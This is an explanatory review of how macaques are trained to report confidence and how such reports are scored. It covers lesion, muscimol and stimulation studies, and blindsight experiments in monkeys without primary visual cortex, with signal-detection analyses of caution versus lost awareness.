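# When monkeys perform correctly but report not knowing: lesion and inactivation studies, and the comparison with language models

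## How a monkey reports confidence and how the report is scored

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own mental processes, as when a person doubts an answer they have just given. Psychologists usually study it in people by asking how sure they are. A monkey cannot reply in words, so experimenters teach it to make a second response in addition to its answer on a task, and they set the rewards so that the monkey earns the most when this response reflects its actual chance of being right. Some monkeys with brain damage, or with one brain area silenced by a drug, still choose correctly, but their second response suggests that they saw nothing or do not know. Such cases are relevant to how a brain monitors itself, and they may also offer a comparison for language models that answer a question correctly but state that they do not know the answer.

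Middlebrooks and Sommer (2012), in *Neuronal Correlates of Metacognition in Primate Frontal Cortex*, trained two macaques to report confidence by betting on their answers. At the start of a trial, the monkey looks at a spot in the center of a screen. A target flashes at one of four places, and between 17 and 67 milliseconds later masks cover all four, often too soon for the monkey to tell where the target was. The monkey answers by moving its eyes to one of the places, but gets no reward or feedback until it has placed a bet. It looks back at the central spot, two symbols appear, and it chooses a high or low bet by looking at one of them. A high bet earns five drops of water if the answer was correct, and no water and a five-second delay if it was wrong. A low bet earns three drops after a correct answer and two after an error.

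Each trial produces two records. The first eye movement shows whether the monkey got the task right, and its performance is measured from these answers over many trials. The eye movement to the bet is a confidence report, a trained response that experimenters take as a sign of how likely the animal is to be right. Across all their sessions, the two monkeys bet high after 71 per cent of their correct answers and low after 80 per cent of their errors. Because the records are separate, an experimenter can interfere with the brain and see whether one changes while the other does not.

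### Four kinds of report

Not all the studies in the later sections use bets. The work on monkeys without primary visual cortex, the main entry point for visual signals into the cortex, relies on a "no light" response. On some trials a light appears, and the monkey earns a reward by responding to it. On other trials the screen stays blank, and only a different response, such as touching a separate panel, earns a reward. The blank trials make the "no light" response worth learning, since without them the monkey would always do better by guessing at a light. Strictly speaking, this response classifies what is on the screen and is not a confidence report, because the reward rule does not involve the monkey's chance of being right.

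An opt-out, or escape response, lets the monkey decline a test in return for a small, certain reward. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* summarises an experiment by the psychologist Robert Hampton in which macaques had to pick out a picture they had seen earlier. On some trials they could skip the test for a less preferred food. After long delays, they matched less accurately and declined the test more often. If a correct answer is worth one unit of reward, an error nothing, and the opt-out 0.6, the monkey gains by taking the test only when its chance of success is above 60 per cent.

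When a monkey declines a test, experimenters can't tell whether it would have answered correctly. They therefore make the test compulsory on some trials and optional on others, as in a memory task described in *Working Memory in the Prefrontal Cortex*. If the monkey declines the tests it would fail, it should score better on the tests it chooses than on those it has to take. The timing of the offer also matters. When the option to decline appears next to the possible answers, a monkey that isn't strongly drawn to any answer may decline by default, without having judged anything. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, call this response competition, and note that it is a weaker explanation when the monkey chooses whether to decline before the test or places a bet after it.

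In a post-decision wager, the kind of bet described above, the monkey bets high or low after answering but before learning whether it was right. The payoffs determine when a high bet is worthwhile. Under Middlebrooks and Sommer's rule, a monkey with probability *p* of being right earns on average 5*p* drops from a high bet and 2 + *p* drops from a low one, so it should bet high once *p* exceeds one half, or a slightly higher threshold if it minds the delay. Ferrigno et al. (2019) describe a version in which the monkey collects tokens and exchanges them for food. A high bet wins or loses three tokens and a low bet always gains one, so the break-even probability is two thirds.

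The break-even point can differ even between two animals in one experiment. Miyamoto, Osada and colleagues (2017), in *Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates*, had two macaques bet on whether they had correctly recognised a picture. During training, they adjusted the amounts until each animal chose the two bets about equally often, then kept them fixed. One monkey got 0.8 millilitres for a high bet on a correct answer, while a low bet earned 0.6 if the answer was correct and 0.5 if it was wrong. For the other monkey, the amounts were 1.1, 0.6 and 0.4. Leaving aside the ten-second delay that followed a lost high bet, the first monkey should have bet high when its chance of being right was above 71 per cent, and the second when it was above 44 per cent. The share of high bets alone is therefore a poor measure of how confident an animal is, but a change in that share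 is informative when the animal and the payoffs stay the same.

In that experiment, a low bet earned slightly more after a correct memory answer than after a wrong one, according to the payoffs that Miyamoto and colleagues list. This gives the monkey a reason to try on the memory test even when it is going to bet low. Without such a reason, a drop in confidence could also lower performance. Summaries tend to leave out this difference. The University of Tokyo's *Macaque brains judge confidence of own memory* (2017), for example, describes the low-bet reward as the same small amount whether or not the answer was right.

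Waiting time measures confidence on a continuous scale rather than as a choice between two bets. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, had monkeys answer by putting a hand on one of two pictures and keeping it there. The reward for a correct answer came after an unpredictable delay. The monkey could lift its hand at any time and go on to the next trial, but it then gave up any reward it might have earned. Waiting is more worthwhile when the answer is more likely to be right, so a monkey should wait longer when it is more confident.

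A reward ends the wait, so the experimenter cannot tell how much longer the monkey would have waited. Cai and colleagues therefore measured full waiting times on errors and on catch trials, in which a correct answer brought no reward. For other analyses, they counted a trial as high confidence if the monkey waited out the required period and as low confidence if it left early. They preferred waiting times to high-or-low bets because an animal that is fairly sure may place the same bet as one that is certain.

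One objection to all of these reports is that the animal might have learned to use an outward cue. Wrong answers tend to be slow, so a monkey could do well by betting low whenever it had taken a long time, without any access to the quality of its memory. Miyamoto and colleagues found that errors took longer, but response times before high and low bets did not differ reliably, either among correct answers or among errors. Middlebrooks and Sommer addressed another cue, the delay before the masks, by analysing each delay separately. Even when the difficulty was constant, the bets tracked whether the answers were correct. Such checks rule out only the cues that were tested. Subias and colleagues consider that cue learning cannot fully explain the behaviour of macaques, though they accept that no single task is free of rival explanations. They add that people may also use outward cues when they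 judge their own confidence, so a monkey's use of one would not settle whether it can judge its own.

### Ability and readiness

Anyone who scores a report has to separate how well the subject can tell two things apart from how ready it is to give one of the answers. Signal detection theory, a standard mathematical account of decisions under noise, does this for the task itself. Suppose a monkey must report whether a light came on. Its hit rate is the proportion of light trials on which it reports a light, and its false-alarm rate is the proportion of blank trials on which it does the same. Then

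d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a distance along the standard bell curve. A d′ of zero means that the monkey responds alike to light and blank, and larger values mean that it tells them apart better. The amount of evidence it requires before it reports a light is its criterion. If the monkey becomes more willing to report a light, both rates rise and the criterion falls. As long as the noise in its evidence follows bell curves of equal width, d′ does not move.

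The distinction between sensitivity and bias also applies to confidence reports. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well the reports separate the subject's own correct answers from its errors. Confidence bias is the overall tendency to report high or low confidence, whatever the accuracy, and its simplest measure is the share of high bets. The animal again has a criterion, which is how much evidence it requires before it bets high. A subject can be generally confident and still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that researchers often confuse sensitivity with bias when they interpret data.

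### Sixty trials, three animals

The score that many monkey studies use is the phi coefficient, φ. It is the ordinary correlation, over trials, between being correct and betting high, and it needs only the numbers of trials in the four possible combinations:

φ = [n(correct, high) × n(error, low) − n(correct, low) × n(error, high)] / √[n(correct) × n(error) × n(high) × n(low)]

A value of 1 means that the animal bet high after every correct answer and low after every error, and 0 means that its bets were unrelated to its accuracy. Middlebrooks and Sommer's two monkeys averaged 0.57 and 0.45.

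An invented example shows what φ picks up. Three animals each complete 60 trials and get 40 right, so their performance is identical.

| Animal | Correct, high | Correct, low | Error, high | Error, low | High bets | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 27 | 13 | 6 | 14 | 33 | 0.36 |
| Lost link | 22 | 18 | 11 | 9 | 33 | 0 |
| Lowered confidence only | 14 | 26 | 1 | 19 | 15 | 0.33 |

For the intact animal, the numerator is 27 × 14 − 13 × 6 = 300 and the denominator is √(40 × 20 × 33 × 27), about 844, so the result is 0.36. The animal bets high after 68 per cent of its correct answers and 30 per cent of its errors.

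The animal with the lost link bets high as often as the intact animal, but its bets no longer depend on whether its answers are correct. It bets high after 55 per cent of its correct answers and after 55 per cent of its errors. The information that the intact animal used to judge its answers no longer affects the bet. Counting only the high bets would not reveal this deficit.

The animal with lowered confidence makes less than half as many high bets as before, 15 instead of 33, but it still bets high more often after correct answers (35 per cent) than after errors (5 per cent). It distinguishes its correct answers from its errors about as well as before, but its threshold for betting high has risen. It may feel less sure, but it might equally be less thirsty or less willing to gamble, and the bets alone do not distinguish these possibilities.

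Both animals "perform correctly but report not knowing" in the loose sense that each bets low after more correct answers than the intact animal does (18 and 26, against 13). But their deficits differ. Losing the link is a failure to monitor one's own answers, whereas lowered confidence is a shift in the criterion for reporting and can leave monitoring intact. Much of what follows depends on which deficit a given brain manipulation produced, and some kinds of report distinguish the two poorly.

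### Correcting for bias and difficulty

φ is easy to compute, but it does not keep sensitivity fully apart from bias. With 40 correct answers and 33 high bets, the best φ an animal could reach, by placing every high bet on a correct answer, is 0.78. With only 15 high bets the ceiling drops to 0.41. The animal with lowered confidence scored 0.33 out of a possible 0.41, and the intact one 0.36 out of a possible 0.78, so the small fall in φ between them is no evidence that the sorting got worse. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of a person who is too shy ever to report high confidence: the bets then cannot match the accuracy, however good that person's private judgement may be.

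Task difficulty also distorts φ. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures on large human datasets. On average, φ was 1.34 standard deviations higher in the easiest conditions than in the hardest, and it rose by 0.81 standard deviations when the same ratings were recoded towards higher confidence. A fall in φ after an injection is therefore hard to interpret if the animal also got worse at the task.

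One remedy is the ratio meta-d′/d′. Fleming and Lau start from the fact that task performance limits how good confidence reports can be. A subject that is purely guessing has no information that could separate its correct answers from its errors. The better it performs, the more information its confidence reports can use. An ideal observer would use all the evidence behind its answers when placing its bets. Meta-d′ is the d′ this observer would need on the task for its bets to separate correct answers from errors as well as the real animal's bets did.

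Meta-d′ and d′ are in the same units, so dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives metacognitive sensitivity relative to what the subject's performance would allow. An ideal observer has a ratio of 1. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 as meaning that 30 per cent of the evidence available for the decision is lost by the time the subject reports confidence. The ratio is zero for the hypothetical animal whose confidence no longer tracks its accuracy.

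In Rahnev's tests, the ratio was much less sensitive than φ to difficulty and overall confidence, but it still shifted with both (by −0.18 and 0.27 standard deviations, respectively). Fleming and Lau note that a low ratio may mean either that the evidence behind the bets is noisy or that the animal's criterion for a high bet varies from trial to trial, and that the measure cannot distinguish the two. In practice, φ and the ratio often agree. Miyamoto and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between φ and meta-d′ across sessions, and Cai and colleagues found correlations of 0.79 and 0.74 between φ and a version of the ratio in their two experiments. If both scores fall while d′ and the share of high bets hold steady, that is about the strongest evidence behaviour can provide for a lost link between bets and accuracy.

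Having few trials also makes the score less reliable. If the animal with lowered confidence had placed one more high bet after an error, its φ would have dropped from 0.33 to 0.27. Rahnev split each person's trials into halves and compared the scores. The halves correlated at only 0.42 on average with 50 trials and at 0.86 with 100, so he advises at least 100 trials for studies that compare individuals. Miyamoto and colleagues typically had about 60 trials before each injection and 60 after it, which they divided further among several memory conditions. However, they compared each animal with itself, which Rahnev considers less demanding. They also repeated the procedure in nine sessions for each brain area, and the average over those sessions is more trustworthy than the result of any one session.

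### Disrupting a brain area

Recording brain activity can show that an area is active when a monkey bets high. To find out whether the bet depends on that area, researchers have to interfere with it. Experiments in this field use four methods, which differ mainly in how long the interference lasts.

A permanent lesion destroys or removes brain tissue, so the area certainly no longer functions. But the rest of the brain has weeks or months to adapt, and the surgery may also cut fibres that only pass through the area. Researchers compare the animal's results after surgery with its earlier results or with those of intact monkeys. *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (Kwok, Cai and Buckley, 2019) reports results from monkeys with prefrontal lesions of this kind.

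Muscimol temporarily inactivates the brain tissue around the injection site. It acts on the receptors through which neurons normally inhibit one another, and reduces the neurons' firing for some hours. Miyamoto and colleagues injected 1.5 microlitres at each site, on both sides of the brain, and confirmed with an electrode that the neurons fired less. They tested the monkeys 30 to 90 minutes after the injection ended, and waited at least two days before running a session without an injection, so that none of the drug would remain. In separate sessions, they injected a contrast agent that shows up on a brain scan to check that the fluid went where they intended.

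Transcranial magnetic stimulation needs no surgery. A coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse, which induces an electric current in the cortex underneath and disturbs its activity for a fraction of a second. Because the effect is so short, researchers can test when an area matters. Cai and colleagues delivered a single pulse either 100 milliseconds after the pictures appeared or 100 milliseconds after the monkey had answered. The method is less precise about location, and they acknowledge that the pulse may have reached neighbouring parts of the prefrontal cortex.

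Focused ultrasound sends sound waves through the skull to converge on a small region, which can be well below the cortex, too deep for a magnetic coil to be useful. Depending on the pulse pattern, the change in neural activity may end when the sound stops or last for an hour or more afterward.

All the temporary methods need a control condition that reproduces everything except the disruption itself. An injection displaces tissue and takes time. By the second block of trials the monkey is also more tired and has drunk a good deal of juice, which could change its bets even if the drug had no effect. Miyamoto and colleagues therefore repeated the whole procedure with saline, at the same volume and speed, in eight sessions for each area. For magnetic stimulation and ultrasound, the control is a sham in which the apparatus is in place and makes its noise, but no effective dose reaches the target.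 A magnetic coil clicks and can be felt on the scalp, and some ultrasound pulses are audible. Startling an animal just before it bets may well change its bet, even if its prefrontal cortex is not disrupted.

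## Monkeys without primary visual cortex that locate lights and report none

Researchers first found monkeys of this kind after permanent lesions of the primary visual cortex, also called V1 or the striate cortex, at the back of the brain. V1 receives signals from the eyes through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain, and passes them on to more than thirty other visual areas. Bridge et al., in *Preserved extrastriate visual network in a monkey with substantial, naturally occurring damage*, describe V1 as a detailed map of the visual field, whose neurons respond to local features such as orientation, colour and direction of motion. Each half of the brain maps the opposite half of the view, so someone who loses V1 on the left reports being blind to everything to the right of where they are looking.

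Some signals from the eyes reach the rest of the cortex without passing through V1. Weiskrantz (1996), in *Blindsight revisited*, counts ten places in the brain that receive fibres from the retina, and notes that the routes bypassing V1 contain five times as many fibres as the auditory nerve. One of these routes leads to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes. From there signals can travel through the pulvinar, a large nucleus in the thalamus, to visual areas beyond V1. Another route starts in the lateral geniculate nucleus. Most cells there die after V1 is lost, but the survivors connect directly to later visual areas, including V5, which responds to motion.

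Scientists in the late nineteenth century thought these routes were of no use to a person without V1, according to *Roots of blindsight* (2004). That view changed in the 1970s, when Lawrence Weiskrantz and others tested patients with methods designed for animals. They had patients choose between alternatives or look towards a target, guessing if necessary, rather than describe what they saw. Some patients did very well while insisting that they were blind in the affected part of their visual field and "just guessing". This is called blindsight, and current evidence suggests that only a minority of patients with V1 damage have it. The best-known patient with blindsight, G.Y., lost his left V1 in a road accident at the age of eight. As an adult, he could trace the path of a moving target with his hand anywhere in his blind half-field. Critics suspected that light was scattering into the part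 of the eye that still served normal vision. Weiskrantz answers this with a control that uses the natural blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Patients detected a light in the blind field around this spot but not the same light on the spot itself, whereas scattered light would have let them detect both.

Surgeons had removed almost all of V1 on both sides in Helen, a rhesus monkey. In *Vision in a monkey without striate cortex*, Humphrey (1974) reported that over eight years of work with her, she regained an effective but limited ability to guide her movements by sight. She could find her way around but, as Bridge et al. point out, could not recognise faces or food. Humphrey concluded that she had permanently lost "focal vision" but kept a capacity for "ambient vision", which she did not use at first.

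### Adding trials without a light

Helen's abilities resembled those of the patients, who reported seeing nothing, but she had no way to report whether she saw anything. A monkey that reaches accurately for a light may see it dimly, normally, or not at all. Experimenters can separate these cases in people by asking for a second response. In one study that Weiskrantz describes, G.Y. had two keys to indicate which direction a spot had moved and two more to indicate whether he had any experience of it, however slight. When the spot moved slowly, he reported no awareness but still judged its direction well.

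Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig devised an equivalent for monkeys, published in *Nature* in 1995. They worked with three macaques that had lost V1 in one hemisphere, so they could compare the normal and affected halves of each animal's visual field. They also tested a monkey with an intact V1.

*Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found* (Allen-Hermanson, 2010) describes the localisation task that began the experiment. The monkey pressed a square in the middle of a touch-sensitive screen to start a trial. A light then flashed briefly in one of the four corners, and the monkey earned a reward by touching where it had been. Intact monkeys learn this quickly. The monkeys with lesions were right more than 90 per cent of the time even when the light fell in the affected half of the visual field.

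That score measures performance but is weak evidence of what the animals would report. A light appeared on every trial, so the monkey never had to decide whether there was one, only which corner was most likely. An animal that saw nothing could score just as well if some signal guided its hand by another route.

Cowey and Stoerig therefore added blank trials. To report "no light", the monkey touched a large outlined square that stayed on the screen in the normal half of its visual field. According to Weiskrantz, the animals learned to choose between "light" and "no light" with lights only in the normal field. The experimenters then put probe lights in the affected field to see which of the two learned responses the monkey would make.

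The animals with lesions could do this task when the light was in the normal field. When it was in the affected field, they consistently touched the square that meant "no light", whereas the intact monkey reliably touched the light at the corresponding places. Animals that had located more than nine in ten lights in the affected field now treated nearly all such lights as blanks, even though touching the light still earned a reward.

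The two results come from different trials. In the betting experiments of the previous section, a monkey answered and then reported on that same answer. Here the monkey gave only one response per trial, so when it responded "no light" it did not also locate the light. Comparing the results is valid only if the monkey's vision in the affected field was the same in both tasks. Critics have disputed both this assumption and the meaning of the "no light" response.

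### Brighter lights, pairs of lights and human patients

The faintness of lights in the affected field can't fully explain the 1995 result. Monkeys may ignore faint lights once they have the option, but they also treat lights there as blanks when these are bright enough to locate almost without error. Cowey and Stoerig (1997), in *Visual Detection in Monkeys with Blindsight*, varied the brightness of the flash and found that sensitivity in the affected field was lower by 0.3 to 1.5 log units, so a light there had to be between two and about thirty times as bright for the monkey to locate it equally well. Above that threshold, localisation was almost perfect. They then used lights above the threshold in a test with blank trials, and all three monkeys again responded as if no light had appeared.

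The 1997 paper also includes a test without a "no light" response. The monkeys learned to give one response to a single light and another to two lights. When one light of a pair fell in the affected field, two of the three animals consistently responded as if they had been shown only the light in the normal field. This extends the finding to a different kind of question, but it is weaker evidence on its own. The light in the normal field might have drawn the animal's attention away from the other light, which could not happen on trials with a single light.

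The procedure itself might produce this result, whatever the subject sees. People can help test this possibility because they can take the monkeys' test and also describe what they experienced. Stoerig, Zontanou and Cowey (2002) compared four men with a monkey in *Aware or unaware?* Yoshida and Isa (2015) note in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* that people with blindsight who took the identical task showed a similar split between locating lights and reporting them. The patients' "no light" responses thus agreed with what they said about their own vision. This supports reading the monkeys' response in the same way, although the argument rests on similarity.

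A light that a monkey reports as a blank can still affect its behaviour. An Oxford group tested the three monkeys again, along with a fourth that acquired the same half-blindness later, in *Are hemianopic monkeys and a human hemianope aware of visual events in the blind field?* (2012). The monkeys easily located the targets, which were striped patterns of very high contrast. With rare exceptions they still touched the "no light" area, even when the target was moving. But they took longer to touch it than on trials with no target, although the movement they made was the same.

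A man who was blind in half of his visual field did a similar task and indicated after each reach whether he had been aware of the target. He responded fastest when he was right and aware. When he was unaware, he responded faster when he was right than when he was wrong. The group concluded that the monkeys, like the man, knew that something had happened but did not perceive it as a light. The delay shows that the monkeys' brains distinguished targets from blanks. It does not by itself show that the animals knew anything, because response times can differ without any awareness of the cause.

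### The same test with eye movements

The Oxford results all come from a few monkeys and one kind of apparatus. Yoshida and Isa ran a similar comparison in Japan on two other macaques, T and A, using eye movements instead of touch. They removed the left V1 and waited for performance to stabilise. In a forced-choice task, a target always appeared in one of two places and the monkey had to look at it. In a yes-no task, the target appeared on only 30 per cent of trials, and on the rest the monkey earned its reward by keeping its eyes on the centre for more than 700 milliseconds. The monkeys did both tasks in one session, with identical targets.

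| Target trials with a correct eye movement | Monkey T | Monkey A |
|---|---|---|
| Normal field, forced choice | 100% | 99.5% |
| Normal field, yes-no | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Affected field, forced choice | 93.8% | 92.4% |
| Affected field, yes-no | 50.6% | 58.3% |

In the forced-choice task, a monkey that misses the target still picks the right place half the time by guessing. Correcting for this, Yoshida and Isa estimated that monkey T, which scored 93.8 per cent, identified the target on 87.6 per cent of trials and guessed on the others. For monkey A, the figure was 84.8 per cent. If the animals had used the same information in the yes-no task, they should have looked at the target about that often. Monkey T did so on only 41 of 81 trials, and monkey A on 115 of 197.

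Monkeys T and A both reported far fewer targets than they could locate, but the gap was smaller than in Cowey and Stoerig's 1995 study. The animals in that study hardly ever responded to a light in the affected field once blank trials were possible. T and A responded to more than half of the targets, so it is too strong to say that they reported seeing nothing.

Another experiment comes closer to measuring confidence. In *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys*, macaques with V1 damage on one side searched for a hidden area by moving their eyes, and a visual cue appeared when they found it. The cue helped them learn the location even when it appeared in the affected field, but they stopped searching only when it appeared in the normal field. The researchers took the continued searching as a sign that the monkeys were less confident of having found the place. However, nobody had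 trained the animals to use searching as a report, and a weaker cue might reinforce a movement without being strong enough to end the search.

### When the spared ability appears

Whether monkeys with V1 damage can locate targets in the affected field depends largely on whether they know when to respond. In older experiments on macaques with long-standing lesions, the animals often kept their eyes still when a target appeared in the affected field without warning. They were much more likely to look at it if the spot they were watching went out just as the target appeared. Human patients also do better when the task prompts them to respond, which is one reason for comparing the two species.

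Sepe, Panormita and colleagues (2026), in *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque*, asked whether this ability is present soon after the damage. They tested two macaques three to four weeks after removing part of the right V1, using small white targets at 81 locations across a wide field. In the uncued version of the task, the central spot stayed on and a fifth of the trials had no target. In the cued version, the central spot disappeared as the target appeared, and every trial had a target.

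One analysis covered only the places in the affected field where a monkey never responded correctly without the cue. With the cue, the median share of trials on which the eyes did not move fell from 88.6 to 38.3 per cent in one animal and from 90.9 to 50.9 per cent in the other. But when the animals did move their eyes, they mostly looked in the wrong direction. Misdirected movements rose from 10.0 to 47.7 per cent in the first animal and from 7.7 to 45.5 per cent in the second, while the median share of correct movements stayed below 2 per cent in both. Before the surgery, the same monkeys had looked straight at almost every target in these places, with or without the cue.

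So at this early stage the cue restored the readiness to move more than the ability to find the target. Some of that readiness may have had nothing to do with vision. The cued version included no blank trials, so it is impossible to say how often the vanishing spot alone would have triggered a movement. In the uncued version, the frequency of eye movements on blank trials rose after the lesion from 3.2 to 6.8 per cent in one monkey and from 0.7 to 7.5 per cent in the other, and these movements tended to go towards the edge of the blind region. Sepe and colleagues suggest that the animals may have been checking whether something was there.

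Accurate localisation seems to need more time. Yoshida and Isa's monkeys fell to near chance just after surgery and took about eight weeks to settle above 90 per cent. Cowey's doctoral work in the 1960s, which *Roots of blindsight* reviews, found that sensitivity kept improving for months and that recovery depended on sustained practice. Age at injury also matters. Bridge et al. cite experiments in which macaques that lost V1 on one side at two months old had more residual vision as adults than macaques that lost it in adulthood.

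Bridge et al. studied a seven-year-old macaque, monkey S, that had probably lacked nearly all of V1 since around birth. She leapt between perches and behaved much like her cage mates, and nobody suspected a lesion until she failed at training for an unrelated study. When asked to touch a single coloured character on a screen, she made between 23 and 51 errors per session of up to 40 rewarded trials. Like Helen, she moved about well but did poorly on a visual task. However, nobody measured her vision systematically, and she had no "no light" response for reporting what she saw.

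### The routes that carry it

Experimenters have tried to identify the surviving routes by disabling them one at a time. The evidence is firmest for the superior colliculus, which several groups have damaged or silenced in monkeys that had already lost V1. Monkeys that lose both become worse at looking at or reaching targets in the affected field. *Dissecting the circuit for blindsight to reveal the critical role of pulvinar* treats these experiments as confirming the colliculus's part in blindsight.

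The route beyond the colliculus is less settled. In the traditional account, signals pass from the colliculus to the pulvinar and then to the cortex. The anatomist Jon Kaas and his colleagues doubted this, because the part of the pulvinar that receives input from the colliculus hardly overlaps with the part that projects to the visual areas beyond V1. Cowey and Stoerig favoured a route through the surviving cells of the lateral geniculate nucleus, which reach those areas directly. The review *Implicit Selective Attention* cites an experiment in which temporarily blocking the connection from colliculus to pulvinar impaired residual vision after a V1 lesion. This is good evidence that the pulvinar route contributes, but it does not exclude the geniculate one, and Sepe and colleagues note that the direct connection from the geniculate nucleus to V5 stays active after V1 damage. The pulvinar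 also matters to confidence in monkeys with an intact V1, but that is a separate question from how a monkey without V1 finds a target.

The brain might compensate by strengthening one of these bypasses. If so, monkey S would be likely to show it, since her brain had had years to adapt. Bridge et al. found that her lateral geniculate nucleus, pulvinar and superior colliculus were of normal size, but found little evidence of stronger input from them to V5.

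There is clearer evidence of change in the parietal cortex, which helps turn visual signals into movements. In *The posterior parietal cortex contributes to visuomotor processing for saccades in blindsight*, researchers injected muscimol into part of this cortex in monkeys that had lost V1 on one side. Injections on either side of the brain impaired eye movements to targets in the affected field, an effect unlike that seen in earlier work on intact animals. So after V1 is lost on one side, both hemispheres help direct the eyes to targets in the affected field.

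## Whether the "nothing there" response shows blindness, caution or training

A monkey that touches a light in one task and the "no light" square in another has not told anyone what it sees. The conclusion that it was unaware of the light depends on four premises:

- The monkey's vision of the light was the same in both tasks.
- The monkey was not being cautious. Had it seen the light faintly, it would have reported it.
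- The monkey gives the "no light" response when nothing appears to it, and not when something appears that differs from the lights it learned to report.
- If nothing looks like a light to the monkey, it has no visual experience of the light at all.

Critics have challenged all four. Caution is a good place to start, because its effects can be calculated and experimenters have tested it directly.

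### One signal and a strict criterion

An observer can locate most lights and still report few of them simply by demanding a lot of evidence before it reports one. Suppose that its d′ for a light is 1.5. On blank trials its evidence varies around an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and on light trials it varies around 1.5 with the same spread. The observer reports a light only when the evidence exceeds 2.5. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then

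hit rate = 1 − Φ(2.5 − 1.5) = 0.16

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(2.5) = 0.006

Now the same observer takes a two-choice test. A light always appears in one of two places, and the observer picks the place with more evidence, so its criterion plays no part. The difference between the two places averages 1.5, but both places contribute noise, which raises the standard deviation to √2:

proportion correct = Φ(1.5 / √2) = 0.86

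The observer reports 16 per cent of the lights and gives false alarms on 0.6 per cent of the blanks, yet it is right on 86 per cent of two-choice trials. With the same vision but a criterion of 0.75, halfway between the two averages, it would report 77 per cent of the lights and give false alarms on 23 per cent of the blanks.

In a debate about unconscious perception, the philosophers Phillips and Block discuss this as the "problem of the criterion". A subject who discriminates well but reports nothing may consciously perceive the stimulus but have a conservative criterion for reporting it.

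A criterion as strict as 2.5 can be sensible. If correct "light" and "no light" responses earn the same reward, it maximizes reward when blanks outnumber lights by about 14 to 1. Allen-Hermanson notes that most of the flashes in Cowey and Stoerig's early experiments fell in the normal field. A monkey could have learned that a weak signal from the affected field was rarely worth responding to.

Even so, the monkeys would have to be extraordinarily cautious to produce the 1995 result. On the same assumptions, an animal that finds the right corner out of four on 90 per cent of trials has a d′ of about 2.45. To report fewer than 5 per cent of those lights, it would need a criterion above 4, which would maximise its rewards only if blanks outnumbered lights by more than a thousand to one. Monkeys do not maximise rewards perfectly, and their evidence may not follow bell curves, so the calculation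 rules out only mild caution.

### Measuring sensitivity in both tasks

A better test compares the observer's sensitivity in the two tasks, since sensitivity does not depend on how cautious the observer is. Signal detection theory predicts that sensitivity in the two-choice task, divided by √2 to remove the advantage of comparing two places, should equal sensitivity in the yes-no task. This prediction holds for an observer that is only cautious, but not for one that has lost some of the information it needs for detection.

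Azzopardi and Cowey applied the test in 1997 to G.Y., the patient who lost his left V1 as a child, and used the same stimulus in both tasks. The method matters because, as Michel and Lau explain in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* (2021), ordinary d′ assumes the evidence varies equally on light and blank trials, which is often false in detection tasks. Researchers can avoid the assumption by measuring hit and false-alarm rates at several criteria and plotting one against the other. Greater caution moves an observer along the resulting curve, whereas better vision raises the curve.

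G.Y.'s sensitivity to static targets in his blind field was higher in the forced-choice task than in the yes-no task. In his normal field, the two measures agreed, as theory predicts. Azzopardi and Cowey, in *Blindsight and visual awareness* (1998), repeated the comparison with moving targets and found no difference between the tasks in the blind field. This matters because G.Y. sometimes reports being aware of movement there.

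G.Y. also leaned towards "no" in the yes-no task, but this tendency disappeared when he was told to guess whenever he was unsure, according to Yoshida and Isa. So caution was part of his behaviour, but it did not explain the difference in sensitivity. He is only one person, however, and Michel and Lau mention that he also has a small lesion in the right parietal cortex, whose effects are unclear.

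Monkeys T and A rarely reported targets in the affected field, which could have reflected caution, so Yoshida and Isa ran the equivalent test on them. They varied the share of trials with a target from block to block. Both monkeys looked towards the possible target positions more readily when targets were common and more often kept still when targets were rare, which gave results at several criteria for each animal. The analysis covered 6,043 trials for monkey T and 4,452 for monkey A. Because the curves were lopsided, Yoshida and Isa used Da, a counterpart of d′ that allows the evidence to vary by different amounts on target and blank trials.

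For targets in the affected field, both monkeys were less sensitive in the yes-no task than in the forced-choice task, by 13.2 and 8.9 standard errors. A strict criterion applied to a fixed signal cannot produce that gap. But the monkeys' sensitivity in the yes-no task was clearly above zero, so some information about the target reached the decision to report it.

The gap might still be a general feature of faint vision. To check this, Yoshida and Isa showed the target in the normal field and lowered its contrast from 0.7 to 0.05. They again compared the share of targets each monkey reported with the share its forced-choice score predicted.

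| Targets reported in the yes-no task | Monkey T, expected | Monkey T, found | Monkey A, expected | Monkey A, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint target, normal field | 66.6% | 70.0% | 82.4% | 83.9% |
| High-contrast target, affected field | 87.6% | 50.6% | 84.8% | 58.3% |

With faint targets in the normal field, both monkeys reported about as many as expected, and Da did not differ reliably between the tasks. Monkey A located faint targets about as often as targets in the affected field (91.2 and 92.4 per cent), so the two were well matched in difficulty. The match was less close for monkey T (83.3 and 93.8 per cent).

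The monkeys' bias was also the opposite of what caution would produce. When half the trials had a target, they moved their eyes more readily than was optimal for targets in the affected field. The tendency was equally large in both animals but statistically reliable only in monkey T. Yoshida and Isa suggest that it may have arisen because "yes" required a movement while "no" required keeping still. Slowness does not explain the missed targets either, because the monkeys had 700 milliseconds to respond and made almost all their eye movements within 350.

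### A criterion that wanders

A subtler version of the caution argument survives these comparisons. The calculations so far treat the criterion as fixed within a block. If it drifts from trial to trial, the drift acts like extra noise, and yes-no sensitivity comes out too low:

measured d′ = true d′ / √(1 + s²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the criterion, in the same units as the noise in the evidence. If the cautious observer's criterion varied with a standard deviation of 1, its d′ of 1.5 would appear as 1.06 in the yes-no task. Its two-choice score would not change, because that task needs no criterion.

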